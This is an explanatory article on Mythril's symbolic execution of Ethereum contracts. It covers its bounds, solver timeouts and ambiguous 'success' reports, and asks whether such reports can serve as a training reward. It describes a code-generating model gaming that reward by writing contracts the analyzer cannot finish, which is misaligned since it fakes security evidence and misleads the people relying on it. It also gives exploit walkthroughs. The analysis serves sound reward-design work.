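# Symbolic-execution timeouts and path explosion in code-generation rewards based on Mythril reports

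## What does Mythril do, and how can its report become a reward?

Mythril is an open-source program that searches for security bugs in smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on the Ethereum blockchain. It works through the ways a contract could behave when strangers send it input, then prints a list of suspected bugs. Developers run it before they publish a contract. Because Mythril works automatically, a training process could also use the list to score contracts written by a language model, pushing the model toward code with no reported bugs.

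Mythril limits how long and how far it searches, and a run that hits a limit can return the same empty list of issues as a run that covered everything and found nothing. A model rewarded for empty lists might learn to write safe contracts, but it might also learn to write contracts that Mythril cannot finish analyzing. Which is more likely depends on the steps Mythril takes to analyze a contract.

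### Contracts, transactions and bytecode

A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, which none of them can change without the others noticing. Ethereum's ledger consists of accounts, which can hold code as well as money (ether). An account with code is a smart contract, and its code runs when someone sends it a transaction, which carries input bytes and optionally ether. Between transactions the contract keeps its data in storage, a table of 32-byte slots, so one caller's transaction can change what a later caller is able to do. Most programmers write contracts in Solidity, which a compiler turns into bytecode, a sequence of simple instructions for the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM). Only the bytecode is stored on the blockchain.

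Mueller (2018) points out in *Smashing Ethereum Smart Contracts for Fun and Real Profit* that the code is the only field of an Ethereum account that cannot change after creation. Developers can publish a corrected copy and steer users to it, but anyone can still call the faulty contract.

The Parity wallet accident shows how expensive this gets. In November 2017, a user going by devops199 called a setup function on a library contract that Parity's shared wallets relied on. Nobody had initialized the library, so the call made devops199 its owner. The user then called `kill()`, which deleted the library and froze every wallet that depended on it. Mueller cites loss estimates of $150 million to $300 million.

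In *Beyond the Audit*, Bonuccelli attributes two-thirds of the money stolen in a sample of 135 hacks to failures of operational security, meaning the way teams guard their keys and systems, rather than to faulty code. Bonuccelli writes for Dedaub, a firm that sells help with operational security. Faulty code still matters here because it is the part a code generator controls.

### Symbolic execution on one small function

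The official tutorial for Mythril includes this function:

```solidity
function assert3(uint256 input) public pure {
    assert(input != 23);
}
```

An `assert` marks a condition that the programmer believes will always hold, and the transaction aborts if it doesn't. Here the condition fails for exactly one input, 23. A `uint256` can take 2^256 values, which Mueller compares to the number of hydrogen atoms in the observable universe, so testing the function with random numbers will almost certainly miss 23.

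Symbolic execution deals with all the values at once. The argument enters the program as an unknown, x, instead of as a number. The compiler has turned the `assert` into a conditional jump, so there are two ways to go, and the engine follows both while noting what has to be true of x on each:

- the assertion holds: x ≠ 23
- the assertion fails: x = 23

These formulas are path conditions. A University of Washington course from spring 2026 gives the exact definition: execution reaches a point in the program on a given input precisely when that input satisfies the path condition at that point. In real bytecode the conditions run longer, because the contract must first work out which function the caller wants. The input of a transaction starts with a four-byte selector, which comes from a hash of the function's name and argument types. For `assert3` the selector is 0x546455b5. The function also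 refuses payment. So, leaving aside some checks on the length of the input, the failing path has the condition

selector = 0x546455b5 ∧ payment = 0 ∧ x = 23

Mythril passes formulas like this one to Z3, a solver from Microsoft Research. A solver decides whether any choice of values makes a formula true, and Z3 has three possible answers: satisfiable, together with an example; unsatisfiable; or unknown, when it gives up before deciding. In this case the formula is satisfiable, with x = 23. Turning that into an attack is bookkeeping. Write 23 as a 32-byte number (31 zero bytes, then 17 in hexadecimal), put the selector in front, and the result is a transaction input that anyone can send:

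0x546455b5 00000000…00000017

The tutorial's sample output contains this very string.

An unsatisfiable answer is just as useful. Mueller's paper has a function that rejects any input above 256 and then asserts that four times the input is at most 1,024. The assertion could fail only if some number satisfied both x ≤ 256 and 4x > 1,024. No number does, so Z3's answer amounts to a proof that the failure cannot happen. Claims this obvious are still worth checking, because computer arithmetic wraps around when numbers get too large. The same University of Washington course runs its engine on a 32-bit absolute-value function and finds one input out of four billion, −2,147,483,648, for which the result is negative.

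"Unknown" settles nothing in either direction, and it will matter a good deal for the reward.

Slither, an open-source analyzer from the security firm Trail of Bits, instead uses static analysis. It checks the code for known bad patterns without executing paths or solving for an input. This takes little compute, but static analysis in general loses precision and produces many false alarms on real programs, according to the Washington course.

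### A Mythril run from start to finish

*Practical Smart Contract Security Analysis and Exploitation* (Mueller, 2018) divides a Mythril run into four steps, and the tool's source code gives the details. Mythril comes with a deliberately broken example contract, `killbilly.sol`.

Mythril first compiles the Solidity file to bytecode, or it can fetch the bytecode of a contract that is already on the chain. It analyzes the bytecode alone and uses the Solidity text only to identify the offending line.

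Mythril next simulates the contract's deployment. A contract's creation code runs once and sets up the storage, for instance by recording who the owner is. Mythril's engine, LASER, executes this code symbolically from a made-up creator account. Mythril also sets up a second account for the attacker. Readers can easily recognize the two accounts in reports because the creator's address repeats "affe" and the attacker's repeats "deadbeef".

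The engine then sends the contract a transaction whose input is entirely unknown and follows the possible paths through the contract's functions. Each path that ends normally leaves the storage in some state, and each of those states becomes a starting point for the next transaction. The resulting tree of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of transactions, so Mythril stops after a fixed number of them.

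Mythril finds bugs by running detection modules on the states it explores. Each module is a small piece of code that covers one kind of bug. It registers for particular instructions, and the engine passes it the current state just before or just after executing one of them. One module covers SELFDESTRUCT, the instruction behind the Parity accident. When Mueller ran an early version on Parity's library after the accident, it flagged `kill()` and identified a setup function through which a caller could overwrite the check meant to protect it. Another module, Ether Thief, looks for states in which ether leaves the contract, the recipient is not the creator, and the amount can exceed what that recipient has paid in.

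When a module reaches a suspicious state, Mythril records an issue only if the solver finds a complete sequence of transactions that leads there. For `killbilly.sol`, the sample report in the Mythril README shows the attacker calling `killerize()` with their own address, then `activatekillability()`, and then `commencekilling()`, which executes SELFDESTRUCT and pays out the contract's balance. The report labels the issue as high severity and gives the function and source line.

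Mueller's walkthrough includes an ingenious sequence against a contract that sells tokens for 1 ether each. The contract checks that the payment equals the number of tokens times 10^18 (the number of wei, the smallest unit, in one ether). Z3's solution was an order for 2^253 tokens. Since 10^18 contains the factor 2^18, the required payment is a multiple of 2^256, which EVM arithmetic wraps around to zero. The attacker gets the tokens for nothing and sells them back for ether in a second transaction.

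However, Mythril can report attacks that are practically impossible, because its model is imprecise. In another of Mueller's experiments, the solver returned a solution that overwrote a contract's owner using an address whose hash is exactly zero. The formula allows this, but the odds of finding such an address are 1 in 2^256. False alarms are common enough that *Enhancing Reliability of Symbolic Execution Tools for Smart Contract Analysis* (Ahmad, Ali and colleagues, 2026) adds filtering rules to Mythril for six types of vulnerability. When the report is used as a reward, a false alarm gives a sound contract a score of zero. This wastes training signal and may steer a generator away from harmless code, but it does not let a bug onto the blockchain.

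When it finishes, Mythril prints the issues it found as text or JSON. The JSON report contains an `issues` list, an `error` field and a `success` flag. Each issue has a severity label, a location and a transaction sequence.

### Where the tool comes from, and whether anyone maintains it

Bernhard Mueller introduced Mythril in 2017 while working at the Ethereum company ConsenSys, and described it in the 2018 paper. At the time of the paper, the engine had fewer than 1,500 lines of code and analyzed one call at a time. By November 2018, it followed two transactions by default. Mueller was optimistic early on, arguing in the paper that the EVM is so much simpler than a desktop operating system that an analyzer can cover every path of a typical contract.

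In Consensys Diligence's *MythX Tech* (2019), Mueller recalled that early Mythril used a lot of computing power and covered only some of the known bug types, and wrote that with large projects "something always breaks." By then the team had rebuilt the engine and put Mythril inside MythX, a paid cloud service that combined it with a static analyzer and a fuzzer (a program that tests a contract with many generated inputs). MythX closed on March 31, 2026, according to *MythX Shutdown* by Kim, who promotes a competing scanner.

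The free tool is still available, but hardly anyone seems to be working on it. Version 0.24.8 came out on March 27, 2024, according to the release page of Mythril (2024). It was still the newest version in May 2026, according to depscope's *mythril* page, an automated health check for software packages that gave the project 0 out of 25 points for maintenance. Development has not stopped completely. Good First Issue's *ConsenSysDiligence/mythril* page lists a change to the repository on November 3, 2025, along with 121 open issues. Ahmad and colleagues, writing in August 2026, list active maintenance among their reasons for choosing Mythril, but that is hard to reconcile with the release dates, and they ran an even older version, 0.23.10.

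People still use Mythril. Its pepy.tech page showed about 53,000 downloads over 30 days in August 2026. I wouldn't read that as 53,000 users, because the count includes automated build systems and the downloads are spread thinly over some 300 versions, which looks more like machines copying the whole archive.

 

Researchers also use several versions of Mythril. *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?* (2026), for example, used version 0.24.7 in its comparison. Results for one version may not hold for another.

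Scores from a tool that hardly changes stay comparable from month to month, which is useful for a training reward. But if a generator finds a gap in the analysis, nobody is likely to close it soon.

### From a report to a reward

A language model first learns to write code by imitating existing text. Reinforcement learning then trains it on scores of its own output. For example, if a prompt asks for a savings contract that locks deposits for a year, the model (the generator) writes several versions, and an automatic checker scores each one. Training makes the versions that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. A version's advantage is its score minus that average. If two of eight contracts score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so the first two have an advantage of +0.75 and the other six have −0.25. If all eight score the same, every advantage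 is 0 and the generator learns nothing from that prompt.

No human has to read the contracts, so it is practical to repeat the method many thousands of times. But this also means that the reason for a score has no effect on training. A contract that scored 1 by luck shifts the generator toward similar contracts as strongly as one that deserved the score.

The simplest way to use Mythril as the checker is the clean-report reward:

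R(contract) = 1 if the `issues` list is empty, and 0 otherwise

A reward that required only an empty issue list would be trivial to earn, since a contract with no functions gives Mythril nothing to flag. A sensible designer would therefore also require the contract to compile and pass a set of tests for the requested behavior. The tests rule out useless contracts, but they cover only the behavior that someone thought to test. The costly bugs tend to lie outside it (nobody at Parity tested what happens when a stranger initializes the library), and the empty list is the reward's only evidence that the contract is free of them.

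The formula uses only the list of issues, so both of the following runs would earn a 1. In Mueller's 2018 walkthrough, Mythril reported no issues in a contract with a back door that takes three calls to exploit, because the search stopped at two. A log in a guide by the audit firm MixBytes shows the same result after an old version of Mythril failed to create the contract.

A designer could also grade the report by starting from 1 and subtracting something for each issue, with larger deductions for severe ones. Mythril labels each issue's severity, rating the self-destruct bug in `killbilly.sol` as high and the failed assertion in `assert3` as medium. Graded scores carry more information because a contract with one medium issue outranks a contract with five high ones, and the generator can learn even from a group in which every contract has reported issues. However, a run that ended too early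 with an empty issue list also gets full marks under this scheme, because there is nothing to subtract.

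## How do limits on transactions, loops and depth hide bugs?

Mythril can work as intended and still leave much of a contract unexplored. To keep the search manageable, it follows only short sequences of transactions, a few passes of each loop and paths up to a certain length. A bug beyond any of these limits doesn't appear in its report.

### How fast the paths multiply

Suppose strangers can call f functions of a contract, and there are p paths through each function. One call can then go f·p ways. A second call can follow any of these and again has f·p ways to go, so the number of paths for a sequence of t calls is

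(f·p)^t

Path explosion is the rapid growth in the number of possible paths as calls are added. A contract with 10 functions and 4 paths through each has 40 paths for one call, 1,600 for two, 64,000 for three and about 2.6 million for four.

The formula gives an upper limit because some paths abort, which undoes their changes so later calls can't build on them, and others have conditions that no input satisfies. But the number of paths, p, can still be large. Each independent yes/no decision in a function doubles it, so ten in a row give 1,024 paths. If a loop contains such a decision, each further pass doubles the number again.

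Mythril lets each call come from the creator, the attacker or a third account named "SOMEGUY". This choice adds no paths, because Mythril treats the sender as one more unknown in the formula and leaves the choice to the solver.

The `assert3` function comes from `Exceptions`, a small contract in Mythril's *Tutorial*. One of the contract's bugs takes four calls to reach. The contract has 8 public functions, so there are 8^2 = 64 possible sequences of two calls and 8^4 = 4,096 of four, before counting branches.

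### A bug that takes four calls

`Exceptions` keeps a counter in storage, which starts at zero. Each call to `counter_increase` adds one to it, and the function with the bug depends on the result:

```solidity
function assert5(uint input_x) public view {
    require(counter > 2);    // otherwise the call is rejected
    assert(input_x > 10);    // fails for any input up to 10
}
```

A failed `require` just rejects the call, and Mythril doesn't count that as a bug. A failed `assert` does count. To make this one fail, a caller has to get past the `require` first, and only `counter_increase` can change the counter. After k increases, the path condition for the failure is

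k > 2 ∧ input_x ≤ 10

For k = 0, 1 or 2, the first half of the formula is false for every input, so the formula is unsatisfiable. It becomes satisfiable at k = 3, so the shortest attack is three calls to `counter_increase` and one to `assert5`. With only two calls, an attacker can at most raise the counter to 1 and have `assert5` reject the second call.

The default run in the tutorial reports failures in `assert1` and `assert3` but none in `assert5`. The option `-t 4` raises the transaction limit to four, and Mythril then finds the failure in `assert5` and prints the calls that trigger it, which are three increases followed by `assert5` with the input 3. If the programmer removed `assert1` and `assert3` from the contract, the default run would report no failures, although anyone could still trigger the one in `assert5` with four calls.

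Mythril's command-line source sets the default limit to two transactions, although the tutorial attributes the missed bug to a default of three. The `killbilly.sol` example in the Mythril README also suggests a default of two, because it passes `-t 3` to find a bug that takes three calls, which would be unnecessary if the default were three. The limit doesn't count the contract's deployment, since the trace for `-t 4` lists the deployment and then four calls. A default run therefore covers deployment plus two calls. The tutorial's figure of three may include the deployment, or it may be wrong.

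### The other limits

The same command-line source contains the rest of the defaults:

| Limit | Option | Default | What Mythril leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction bound | `-t` | 2 | Behavior that takes three or more calls |
| Search depth | `--max-depth` | 128 | The rest of any path that gets this deep |
| Loop bound | `-b` | 3 | Paths that repeat a loop more often |
| Call depth | `--call-depth-limit` | 3 | Longer chains of contracts calling other contracts |
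| Search strategy | `--strategy` | breadth-first | Nothing, if the search finishes |
| Dependency pruning | `--disable-dependency-pruning` | on | Code that earlier calls should not affect |

This source seems to date from before July 2023, because the transaction code published with it lacks lines that a Mythril user quoted that month. Anyone building a reward on the latest release, 0.24.8, would do better to set every limit explicitly than to rely on the defaults. Time limits differ from the other limits because their effect depends on the speed of the machine as well as on the contract.

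**Search depth** is roughly the number of jumps a path has taken. An older page of Mythril's documentation, *Security Analysis*, gives the default as 22 and recommends adjusting it for some contracts. The command line now defaults to 128, but in the Mythril source, the function that starts the engine still defaults to 22. A training script that calls this function without setting a depth would get the much shallower search.

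**The loop bound** is easy to exceed with ordinary code. Here is a variation on `assert3`:

```solidity
function countTo(uint256 n) public pure {
    uint256 i = 0;
    while (i < n) { i++; }
    assert(i != 10);
}
```

The assertion fails only for n = 10, after ten passes through the loop. Under the default bound, Mythril should abandon that path long before then and report nothing. It logs the message "Loop bound reached, skipping state", but only at the debug level. The command line shows only errors by default, so users see the message only if they turn logging up to the maximum. Deployment code gets a higher bound of 128, to give the contract a better chance of deploying.

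**Call depth** applies within a single transaction, when one contract calls another, which calls a third, and so on.

The search strategy decides which unfinished path the engine continues next. Breadth-first search executes all the states at one level before moving to the next, while depth-first search follows one path to its end before starting another. Mythril also has two random strategies, one of which favors shallow states. The choice among these strategies doesn't change the result if the search finishes, but if time runs out, it determines which parts of the contract remain unexplored. Beam search, which is off by default, can change the result even when the search finishes, because it discards all but a fixed number of states.

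norhh, one of Mythril's developers, has described most of these defaults as large enough for most contracts, and expects that users will need to raise the loop bound and the call depth only in exceptional circumstances. That may well be true of typical contracts written by people. But `countTo` is only a few lines long, and nothing about it is exotic.

### Pruning, and the price of another call

Mythril can analyze sequences of calls only because it drops those it treats as redundant. The simplest rule applies when a call leaves the contract's storage unchanged and moves no ether. The next call would then start from a state that Mythril has already analyzed. This argument, which appears in a comment in Mythril's source code, is sound. As a precaution, Mythril keeps any call that might have carried ether or that called another contract.

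The rule works very well on `Exceptions`, where only `counter_increase` changes storage and no function accepts ether, so just one state survives each round. Four rounds then take 4 × 8 = 32 function runs, compared with 8 + 64 + 512 + 4,096 = 4,680 without pruning. The rule saves no runs in a contract where every function writes to storage.

The tool in *MPro* (Zhang, Ganesh and colleagues, 2019), built on Mythril, first runs the static analyzer Slither to find which variables each function reads and writes. It then follows one call with another only if the second function reads a variable that the first one writes. In one of the paper's examples, a contract's two functions are `setOwner`, which makes the caller the owner, and `kill`, which destroys the contract if the owner calls it. Of the four possible pairs of calls, only the attack, `setOwner` followed by `kill`, satisfies the rule.

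The comparison of MPro with Mythril 0.20.0 used 100 real contracts, which averaged 259 lines of code. Customers had submitted 32 of them to a commercial scanner, and the other 68 were deployed in January 2019.

- For two calls with no time limit, the average run took 176 seconds with MPro and 301 with Mythril.
- For three calls with a limit of two hours, the averages were 856 and 1,262 seconds. Twelve contracts hit the limit with MPro and 20 with Mythril.

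The paper reports speedups of 1.92 times for two calls and 2.89 times for three. The ratios of the average times are smaller, about 1.7 and 1.5, presumably because the researchers averaged the speedups of individual contracts. Contracts that took Mythril more than ten minutes gained the most, with speedups of 4.45 and 6.51 times. Zhang and colleagues also removed the time limit for the 20 contracts that Mythril had failed to finish, but gave up after more than two days.

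With no time limit, the two tools produced identical reports, but this is weak evidence that MPro's rule doesn't miss bugs. For example, a contract could have two separate switches, A and B, and a withdrawal function that pays anyone once both are on. An attacker would turn on A, turn on B and then withdraw. The function that turns on B doesn't read anything written by the function that turns on A, so MPro's rule, as the paper describes it, would skip this sequence. The comparison was unlikely to reveal such a gap, because neither tool found a bug in the real contracts that took three calls.

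That last finding is also the best available argument for a limit of two calls. In 34 of the 100 contracts, the tools reported bugs that took more than one call, and two calls were enough for all of those bugs. However, the researchers didn't check whether the reported bugs were real or whether the tools had missed any, and Mythril didn't finish analyzing a fifth of the contracts at three calls.

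Mythril soon got dependency pruning of its own. The changelog for version 0.21.2 announces a "read/write dependency map" that makes analysis of several transactions "blazingly fast", according to Mythril's package page. After the first call, the engine re-enters a familiar piece of code only if something written in the previous call could affect it or the code that follows. ConsenSys Diligence's *Smashing Smart Contracts* (2019) lists a further rule that would rescue the attack with two switches: the engine also follows a path if it writes to a variable that some other code reads. The slides include total times for 63 small test contracts:

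| Calls | No pruning | Dropping calls that change nothing | Dependency pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 297 s | – | – |
| 2 | 2,346 s | 1,919 s | 1,152 s |
| 3 | 9,943 s | 6,072 s | 2,242 s |
| 4 | too long | 13,312 s | 7,440 s |

Dependency pruning makes a third call practical, but four calls still take 25 times as long as one, even on toy contracts written to demonstrate one weakness each. According to a comment in the Mythril source, part of the pruning mechanism might break under any search strategy other than breadth-first, so a user who switches strategy to save time may also change the results.

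The most recent attempt to slow the growth is the improved state merging listed in the release notes for version 0.24.8 (SourceForge, 2024). Merging combines several end states into one, so the next call has fewer starting points, but the formulas get longer, which makes more work for the solver.

Suppose a training run has 1,000 prompts and the generator writes eight contracts for each. At the 2019 average of 301 seconds, one machine would take about 28 days to analyze two calls for all 8,000 contracts. Three calls would take about 117 days, even with the two-hour limit. Newer versions and more machines would shorten this a lot, but each extra call would still multiply the analysis time, which gives reward designers a strong incentive to leave the bound at two.

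### A real contract that Mythril mostly didn't finish

The transaction bound can hide ordinary functions as well as elaborate attacks. In *How to make Mythril analyze all functions to their regular end at RETURN/STOP?*, issue 1777 on Mythril's GitHub page, gsalzer (2023) wanted to run a check at the end of every function, at the RETURN or STOP instruction that ends a successful call. The user wrote a small detection module that reported each function whose RETURN the engine reached, and ran it on `ShieldController`, a deployed contract with 21 public functions.

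Mythril stopped after about a minute. It had reached the end of the constructor and of one function that wasn't part of the contract, but none of the contract's 21 functions appeared.

The problem had several causes. The module did not watch for STOP, the instruction that ends functions that return no value. Watching for STOP as well brought in seven functions. norhh then traced part of the problem to two lines in which the contract deploys another contract and stores its address. These lines triggered a bug in Mythril's exploration, and norhh changed the code. With the new version and a single transaction, the module reported 10 of the 21 functions.

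Different settings accounted for most of the rest. Asking for breadth-first search made no difference, since it is the default. norhh found that a transaction bound of three left only four functions missing. gsalzer got down to three missing functions with `--unconstrained-storage`, which treats the initial contents of storage as unknown.

gsalzer objected that Mythril ought to cover every function within one transaction, and that anything less was a bug. norhh replied with the example of a withdrawal function that works only if a flag is set. If an earlier call has to set the flag, no single call can get to the end of the function. Many of the missing functions in `ShieldController` look like this. They have names such as `changeBonus` and `transferOwnership`, and they probably reject everyone until someone has called `initialize` to appoint a governor. `receiveOwnership` presumably needs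 a call to `transferOwnership` as well, which would make it the third call in the sequence.

The figures somewhat overstate how much code Mythril failed to reach. It mislabeled `bonus()` as another function, `controller()`, so it may have finished `bonus()` and reported it under the wrong name. Another user described a similar case in the same thread as late as January 2025.

### Starting from any storage

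Leaving storage unconstrained can avoid the transaction bound. Normally the engine starts from the storage left by deployment and has to reach every later state call by call. If the initial storage is unknown, one call can stand for the last call of a sequence of any length. In `assert5`, the counter becomes an unknown c, and the path condition is c > 2 ∧ input_x ≤ 10. The solver can satisfy that immediately, so Mythril should find the bug with `-t 1`.

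The drawback of treating storage as unknown is more false alarms, because the solver may choose storage values that no sequence of calls could produce. For example, suppose a contract records its creator as the owner and has no function to change this. The solver can still make the attacker the owner, and Mythril may then report that the attacker can withdraw all the money.

Mythril has a command, `safe-functions`, that makes this trade. It leaves storage unconstrained, turns off dependency pruning and analyzes one transaction. The developers evidently wanted a stricter search before declaring code safe. But the loop bound and the other limits still apply, and the way Mythril compiles its list of safe functions undoes some of the benefit. The command starts with all the contract's functions, removes those with a reported issue, and prints the rest as "deemed safe", so a function that the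 engine never finished analyzing stays on the list.

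## What does Mythril report when the solver or the clock runs out?

A transaction bound or loop bound cuts off the search at the same place every time. Mythril also has time limits, which cut it off wherever the analysis happens to be at that moment. Mythril's command-line source contains these defaults:

| Time limit on | Option | Default |
|---|---|---|
| One solver query | `--solver-timeout` | 10,000 milliseconds |
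| The simulated deployment | `--create-timeout` | 10 seconds |
| The whole analysis | `--execution-timeout` | 86,400 seconds (one day) |

As with the other limits, a training script should set all three explicitly.

### From "unknown" to a missing issue

Suppose a contract makes an external call, and the caller can influence where it goes. Mythril has a detection module that checks whether an attacker could direct the call to their own address. Silva (2024), in *Request for Guidance on Mythril's Code Transformation Process*, lists two conditions that this module adds to the path condition. The call has to come with more than 2,300 units of gas (the fee for computation on Ethereum), and its destination has to be the attacker's address. The full formula is

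path condition ∧ gas > 2,300 ∧ destination = 0xdeadbeef…deadbeef

norhh replied to Silva that most of the detection modules probably combine conditions in this way.

Z3's answer passes through several layers of code, the lowest of which is a wrapper that returns satisfiable, unsatisfiable or unknown. Some formulas crash Z3, and the wrapper returns "unknown" for those too. It logs the crashes at a level that the command line hides by default. A solver can also return "unknown" before its time is up. *SMT Solver Outputs*, from the documentation for a different solver, cvc5, gives the example of formulas with quantifiers, such as "for all x".

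Lightrun, a site that copies GitHub issues, has an error trace from version 0.22.14 that shows the layers above the wrapper. The detection module calls `get_transaction_sequence` to get an example attack. That function calls `get_model`, which runs the query and is supposed to return a value for each unknown.

If no such values exist, Mythril signals this to the module by raising an exception called `UnsatError`. Mythril also has a `SolverTimeOutException`, which is a subclass of `UnsatError`. Both exceptions have the same description, "denoting the unsatisfiability of a series of constraints", which is wrong for a timeout.

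Mythril's module for multiple external calls in one transaction shows what happens next. Shortened a little, the relevant lines are:

```python
try:
    sequence = get_transaction_sequence(...)
except UnsatError:
    continue        # skip this candidate
```

In Python, `except UnsatError` also catches subclasses of `UnsatError`, including the timeout exception. A timeout therefore has the same effect as a proof that the attack is impossible, and the module drops the candidate and moves on.

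This explanation depends on the inference that `get_model` raises `SolverTimeOutException` for an unknown answer, which the documentation doesn't state explicitly. The exception's name strongly suggests it. The surrounding code also supports it, because `get_transaction_sequence` has to return concrete transactions and an unknown answer supplies no values to put in them.

Mythril also uses the solver to prune paths. When execution reaches a branch, it can check whether any input satisfies the path condition, and abandon the path if none does. By default it checks every time, and users can lower the rate with `--pruning-factor`. The function responsible is `is_possible`, and according to Mythril's documentation, it returns only true or false. An unknown answer has to count as one or the other:

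- If it counts as true, the engine continues along a path that may be impossible. This wastes time but doesn't hide anything.
- If it counts as false, the engine abandons the path along with everything that later calls could have done from there.

Mythril is more likely to keep the path than to drop it when Z3 times out. A separate exception for timeouts would have little point if all of Mythril's code treated them as proofs of impossibility, and path pruning is the obvious place to treat them differently. Anyone building a reward should check `is_possible` in the release they use. Even if Mythril keeps the path, a bug at the end of it appears in the report only if Z3 returns "satisfiable" when the module checks the issue.

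That last query is often the hardest one on the path. It includes the module's own conditions, and the trace from version 0.22.14 shows that `get_model` also receives a list of quantities to minimize, presumably to keep the example attacks short and readable. Finding the smallest solution can take much longer than finding any solution, so Z3 may time out on a query it could have solved without the minimization.

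### Which formulas take too long

A long formula can still be easy to solve. Certora, which makes a verification tool for smart contracts, says in its documentation that solvers can handle many formulas with millions of variables, and that chip designers have relied on them for decades. It lists the number of paths, accesses to storage and memory, and arithmetic as sources of difficulty. Certora's tool encodes a program's branches into the formula, whereas Mythril writes a separate formula for each path. For Mythril, additional paths therefore mostly mean more queries, while arithmetic and storage make the individual queries slower.

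**Multiplication** is the clearest case. A solver typically treats a 256-bit number as 256 separate true/false unknowns. To add two such numbers, it needs a small adding circuit for each bit, or 256 in total. Long multiplication combines each bit of one number with each bit of the other. Even after dropping everything that overflows, this leaves

256 + 255 + … + 1 = 256 · 257 / 2 = 32,896

products of two bits, and the solver still has to add them up. If one of the numbers is a constant, most of this work disappears. `price * amount` is therefore fairly easy when the programmer has fixed the price, and much harder when an earlier caller could have set it. Financial contracts multiply unknowns all the time. Many token exchanges, for instance, check after each trade that the product of their two reserves hasn't fallen.

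**Exponentiation** is worse, because solvers' language for fixed-width numbers has no operation for it. An analyzer has to write the power out as repeated multiplication or approximate it.

Solvers can't work backward from a hash to its input, because Ethereum's hash function was designed to prevent that. Symbolic analyzers usually replace the hash with a made-up function that obeys a few simple rules. This keeps the formulas manageable, but it also allows solutions like the one in Mueller's experiment, where an address hashes to zero. Hashes are hard to avoid because Solidity uses them to decide where to store each entry of a mapping, and token contracts normally keep balances in a mapping.

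Unknown array positions force the solver to consider separate cases. If a contract writes to position i and then reads position j, the result depends on whether i = j. After n writes to unknown positions, a single read could return any of n + 1 values. Transaction input causes a similar problem. In Silva's example, the destination address consists of 20 bytes of input, and the formula contains a separate condition for each byte in case the input ends before that byte.

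Certora also says that slight changes to the input that don't affect the property in question often make a formula tractable. So whether Z3 finishes within ten seconds depends on how a programmer writes a function as well as on what it does.

### From one day to one minute

A one-day limit is reasonable for a developer with one important contract, though it can be confusing. In *Mythril is producing one liner success report without details*, lipibpp (2024) describes running Mythril on seven contracts from a supply-chain project. One run went on for an hour without output. norhh explained that the default timeout is large and suggested lowering it with `--execution-timeout`.

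A training run would need a limit far below a full day. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts with eight contracts each, one machine would need 8,000 days, or about 22 years, if every analysis used its full day. With a limit of 60 seconds, the worst case is 8,000 minutes, or about five and a half days on one machine running one analysis at a time and a little over two hours with 64 running at once. The slowest contracts matter most, because the generator can't calculate advantages for a group until all eight scores are in.

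A limit of 60 seconds would stop many analyses early, however, given the 2019 average of 301 seconds for two calls.

The solver timeout also has to shrink. If Z3 can spend 10 seconds on each query, six queries without an answer use up the whole minute. With a one-second solver timeout, the run has room for 60 such queries, so the engine gets further into the contract. But Z3 then returns "unknown" for every formula that it would have solved in two or five seconds. A shorter solver timeout therefore means that fewer bugs are missed because the engine never reaches them, but more are missed because Z3 doesn't have time to confirm them.

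The result also depends on what else the computer is doing, because Mythril's timer measures wall-clock time rather than work done. If 64 analyses share 32 processor cores, each gets through about half as much before the deadline. Mythril could report a bug in a contract on a lightly loaded machine and return an empty list for the same contract on a busy one. This adds noise to the generator's reward, and the noise gets worse when engineers run more analyses on each machine to save money.

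According to Mythril's documentation, Mythril stops at the execution timeout and prints the issues it has found. Stopping early can shorten this list but can't add false alarms. If the list contains an issue, a score of 0 is as justified as after a full run, but a graded reward would probably deduct too little, since the rest of the contract may contain more bugs. If the list is empty, the report has no information about the part of the contract that Mythril didn't reach.

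Mythril may leave a bug out of its report even after detecting it. According to its documentation, the function `check_potential_issues` runs at the end of each transaction, checks the suspicious states collected along the way, and keeps the valid ones. The delay makes sense because a transaction that fails later undoes everything it did. But if time runs out after a module has recorded a suspicious state and before the transaction ends, the issue will probably be missing from the report.

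Relying on Mythril to enforce its own time limit would also be unwise. Lightrun's *--execution-timeout fails* describes a user who scanned a large set of contracts in 2019 with a limit of 900 seconds and found two processes that had used roughly 14 and 26 hours. The user later blamed Docker, which ran Mythril in isolated containers. A scheduled cleanup job had apparently interfered with containers as they started. The user hadn't proved this, but the problem went away after a change to the setup.

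A training system needs its own timer to kill stuck processes, whatever the cause. A killed process may leave no report, and the designer has to decide how to score that. An easy mistake is to write a script that starts with an empty list and adds any issues it can read from the output, which would give a missing report full marks.

### A clean report on a contract that was never deployed

The 10-second limit on deployment can do the most damage of the three time limits. Mythril's transaction code loops over the states that deployment leaves and starts every call from one of them. If there are none, Mythril doesn't analyze any functions.

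The log in the MixBytes guide records such a run. An old version of Mythril warned that the creation step had produced no contract and recommended raising `--max-depth` or `--create-timeout`. The next line reported a successful analysis with no issues. The warning appeared because MixBytes had turned on detailed logging. At the later default log level, a user would see the success message without the warning.

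lipibpp's other six contracts may be a more recent example. For each of them, Mythril printed one line saying that it had completed the analysis successfully and found no issues. norhh replied that, if the runs were quick, the files probably held interfaces or abstract contracts. These are templates with some of their functions missing, so nobody can deploy them. In that case, the six reports said nothing about the safety of the project, although all of them announced success.

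Files that define several contracts pose a similar problem. According to Mythril's documentation, it analyzes only the last contract the compiler outputs unless the user names one. If a generator writes a savings vault and a small helper contract in one file, a clean report may cover only the helper. Tests of the requested behavior would reject an abstract contract, but they wouldn't reveal this problem because they would test the vault.

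### What "success" means in the output

A Mythril user complained about exactly this ambiguity in 2018. The GitHub issue, which survives in Lightrun's *Timeout and max-depth results*, reported that Mythril returned the following output whenever it hit the time limit or the depth limit:

```json
{"error": null, "issues": [], "success": true}
```

The user pointed out that there was no real way to distinguish this from a complete search that found nothing, and asked for a separate indicator. They called it "quite a critical flag" and thought they had raised it before. In December, norhh explained that the issue's "enhancement" label only described the type of request, and that the issue didn't have a priority yet. On February 8, 2019, another maintainer, JoranHonig, wrote that the many changes leading up to version 0.20.0 should have resolved the problem, then closed the issue and invited people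 to reopen it if anything remained.

The later command-line source gives little reason to think that the changes did resolve it. After the analysis, it prints the report, counts the issues, and sets the exit code, the number by which a program tells other programs how it went. There is no separate case for a run that reached a limit:

| What happened | Text output | JSON output | Exit code |
|---|---|---|---|
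| Mythril found issues | List of issues | Issues in the list | 1 |
| Mythril finished and found none | Success, no issues | Empty list, `success` true | 0 |
| Mythril hit a limit and had found none | Success, no issues | Empty list, `success` true | 0 |
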